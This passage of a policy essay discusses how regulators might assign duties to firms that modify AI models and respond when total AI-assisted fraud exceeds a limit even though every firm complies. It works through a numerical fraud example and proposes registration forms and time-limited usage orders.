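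Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and covering modifications in any rules for original developers. If harms continue, they would later add direct duties for downstream developers. These duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the downstream developer either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. The downstream developer would have to register, then show that the risk was acceptable or reduce it.

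The EU already has a narrower version of this. According to Tse and colleagues, a firm that modifies a model takes on the provider's duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In early 2025, the EU's AI Office expected this rule to apply to very few firms.

The order Williams and colleagues propose is sensible for severe dangers, but it would miss harms that accumulate. If 5,000 firms each make a small change that adds £20,000 a year to fraud losses, the total is £100 million a year, though no single firm has created an unacceptable risk. A firm that weakens safeguards by accident might also not realise it should register. A short registration form for any modified model above a certain number of users would solve part of this problem. The form could cover only the original model, the purpose and the approximate amount of use. The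 regulator could then see the total without making every small firm produce a safety case.

### What if every firm complies and the total is still too high?

Suppose a country sets a limit of £100 million a year on AI-assisted fraud, and the total reaches £140 million. Five companies, all of which have obeyed the law, each host a model that accounts for £20 million. Copies of open-weight models together account for £25 million, and services based abroad account for £15 million.

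The regulator should first ask what has changed. If use has grown, it could slow the rate at which new customers are added. If criminals have found a new technique, better filters may help more. The regulator should also check the risk estimate, but it shouldn't wait for certainty before taking easy steps that it can reverse.

If the regulator relied only on the five companies, they would have to cut their share of the fraud by 40%. Suppose it instead persuaded banks to delay suspicious payments, and this reduced all the fraud by 20%. The total would fall to £112 million, of which the five companies' models would account for £80 million. The companies would then have to cut only £12 million, or 15% of their share. If a third of the fraud they prevented moved to open or foreign models, they would have to cut £18 million, or about 23%.

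New bank procedures take time, so in an emergency the regulator might have to begin with temporary usage limits on all five hosted models, which would require legal authority. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but a company whose own model is acceptable could object that it isn't responsible for the excess risk. A legislature could avoid that dispute by authorizing the regulator in advance to tighten the rules for every developer at once, including those that have complied, if the estimated total risk passes a published level.

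Such a power would be easy to abuse or to leave in force too long. The regulator should therefore give each order an expiry date and publish a prediction of how much harm it will prevent. If fraud through the five models falls by £18 million and fraud through other models rises by the same amount, the regulator should end the limits and spend more on defences.
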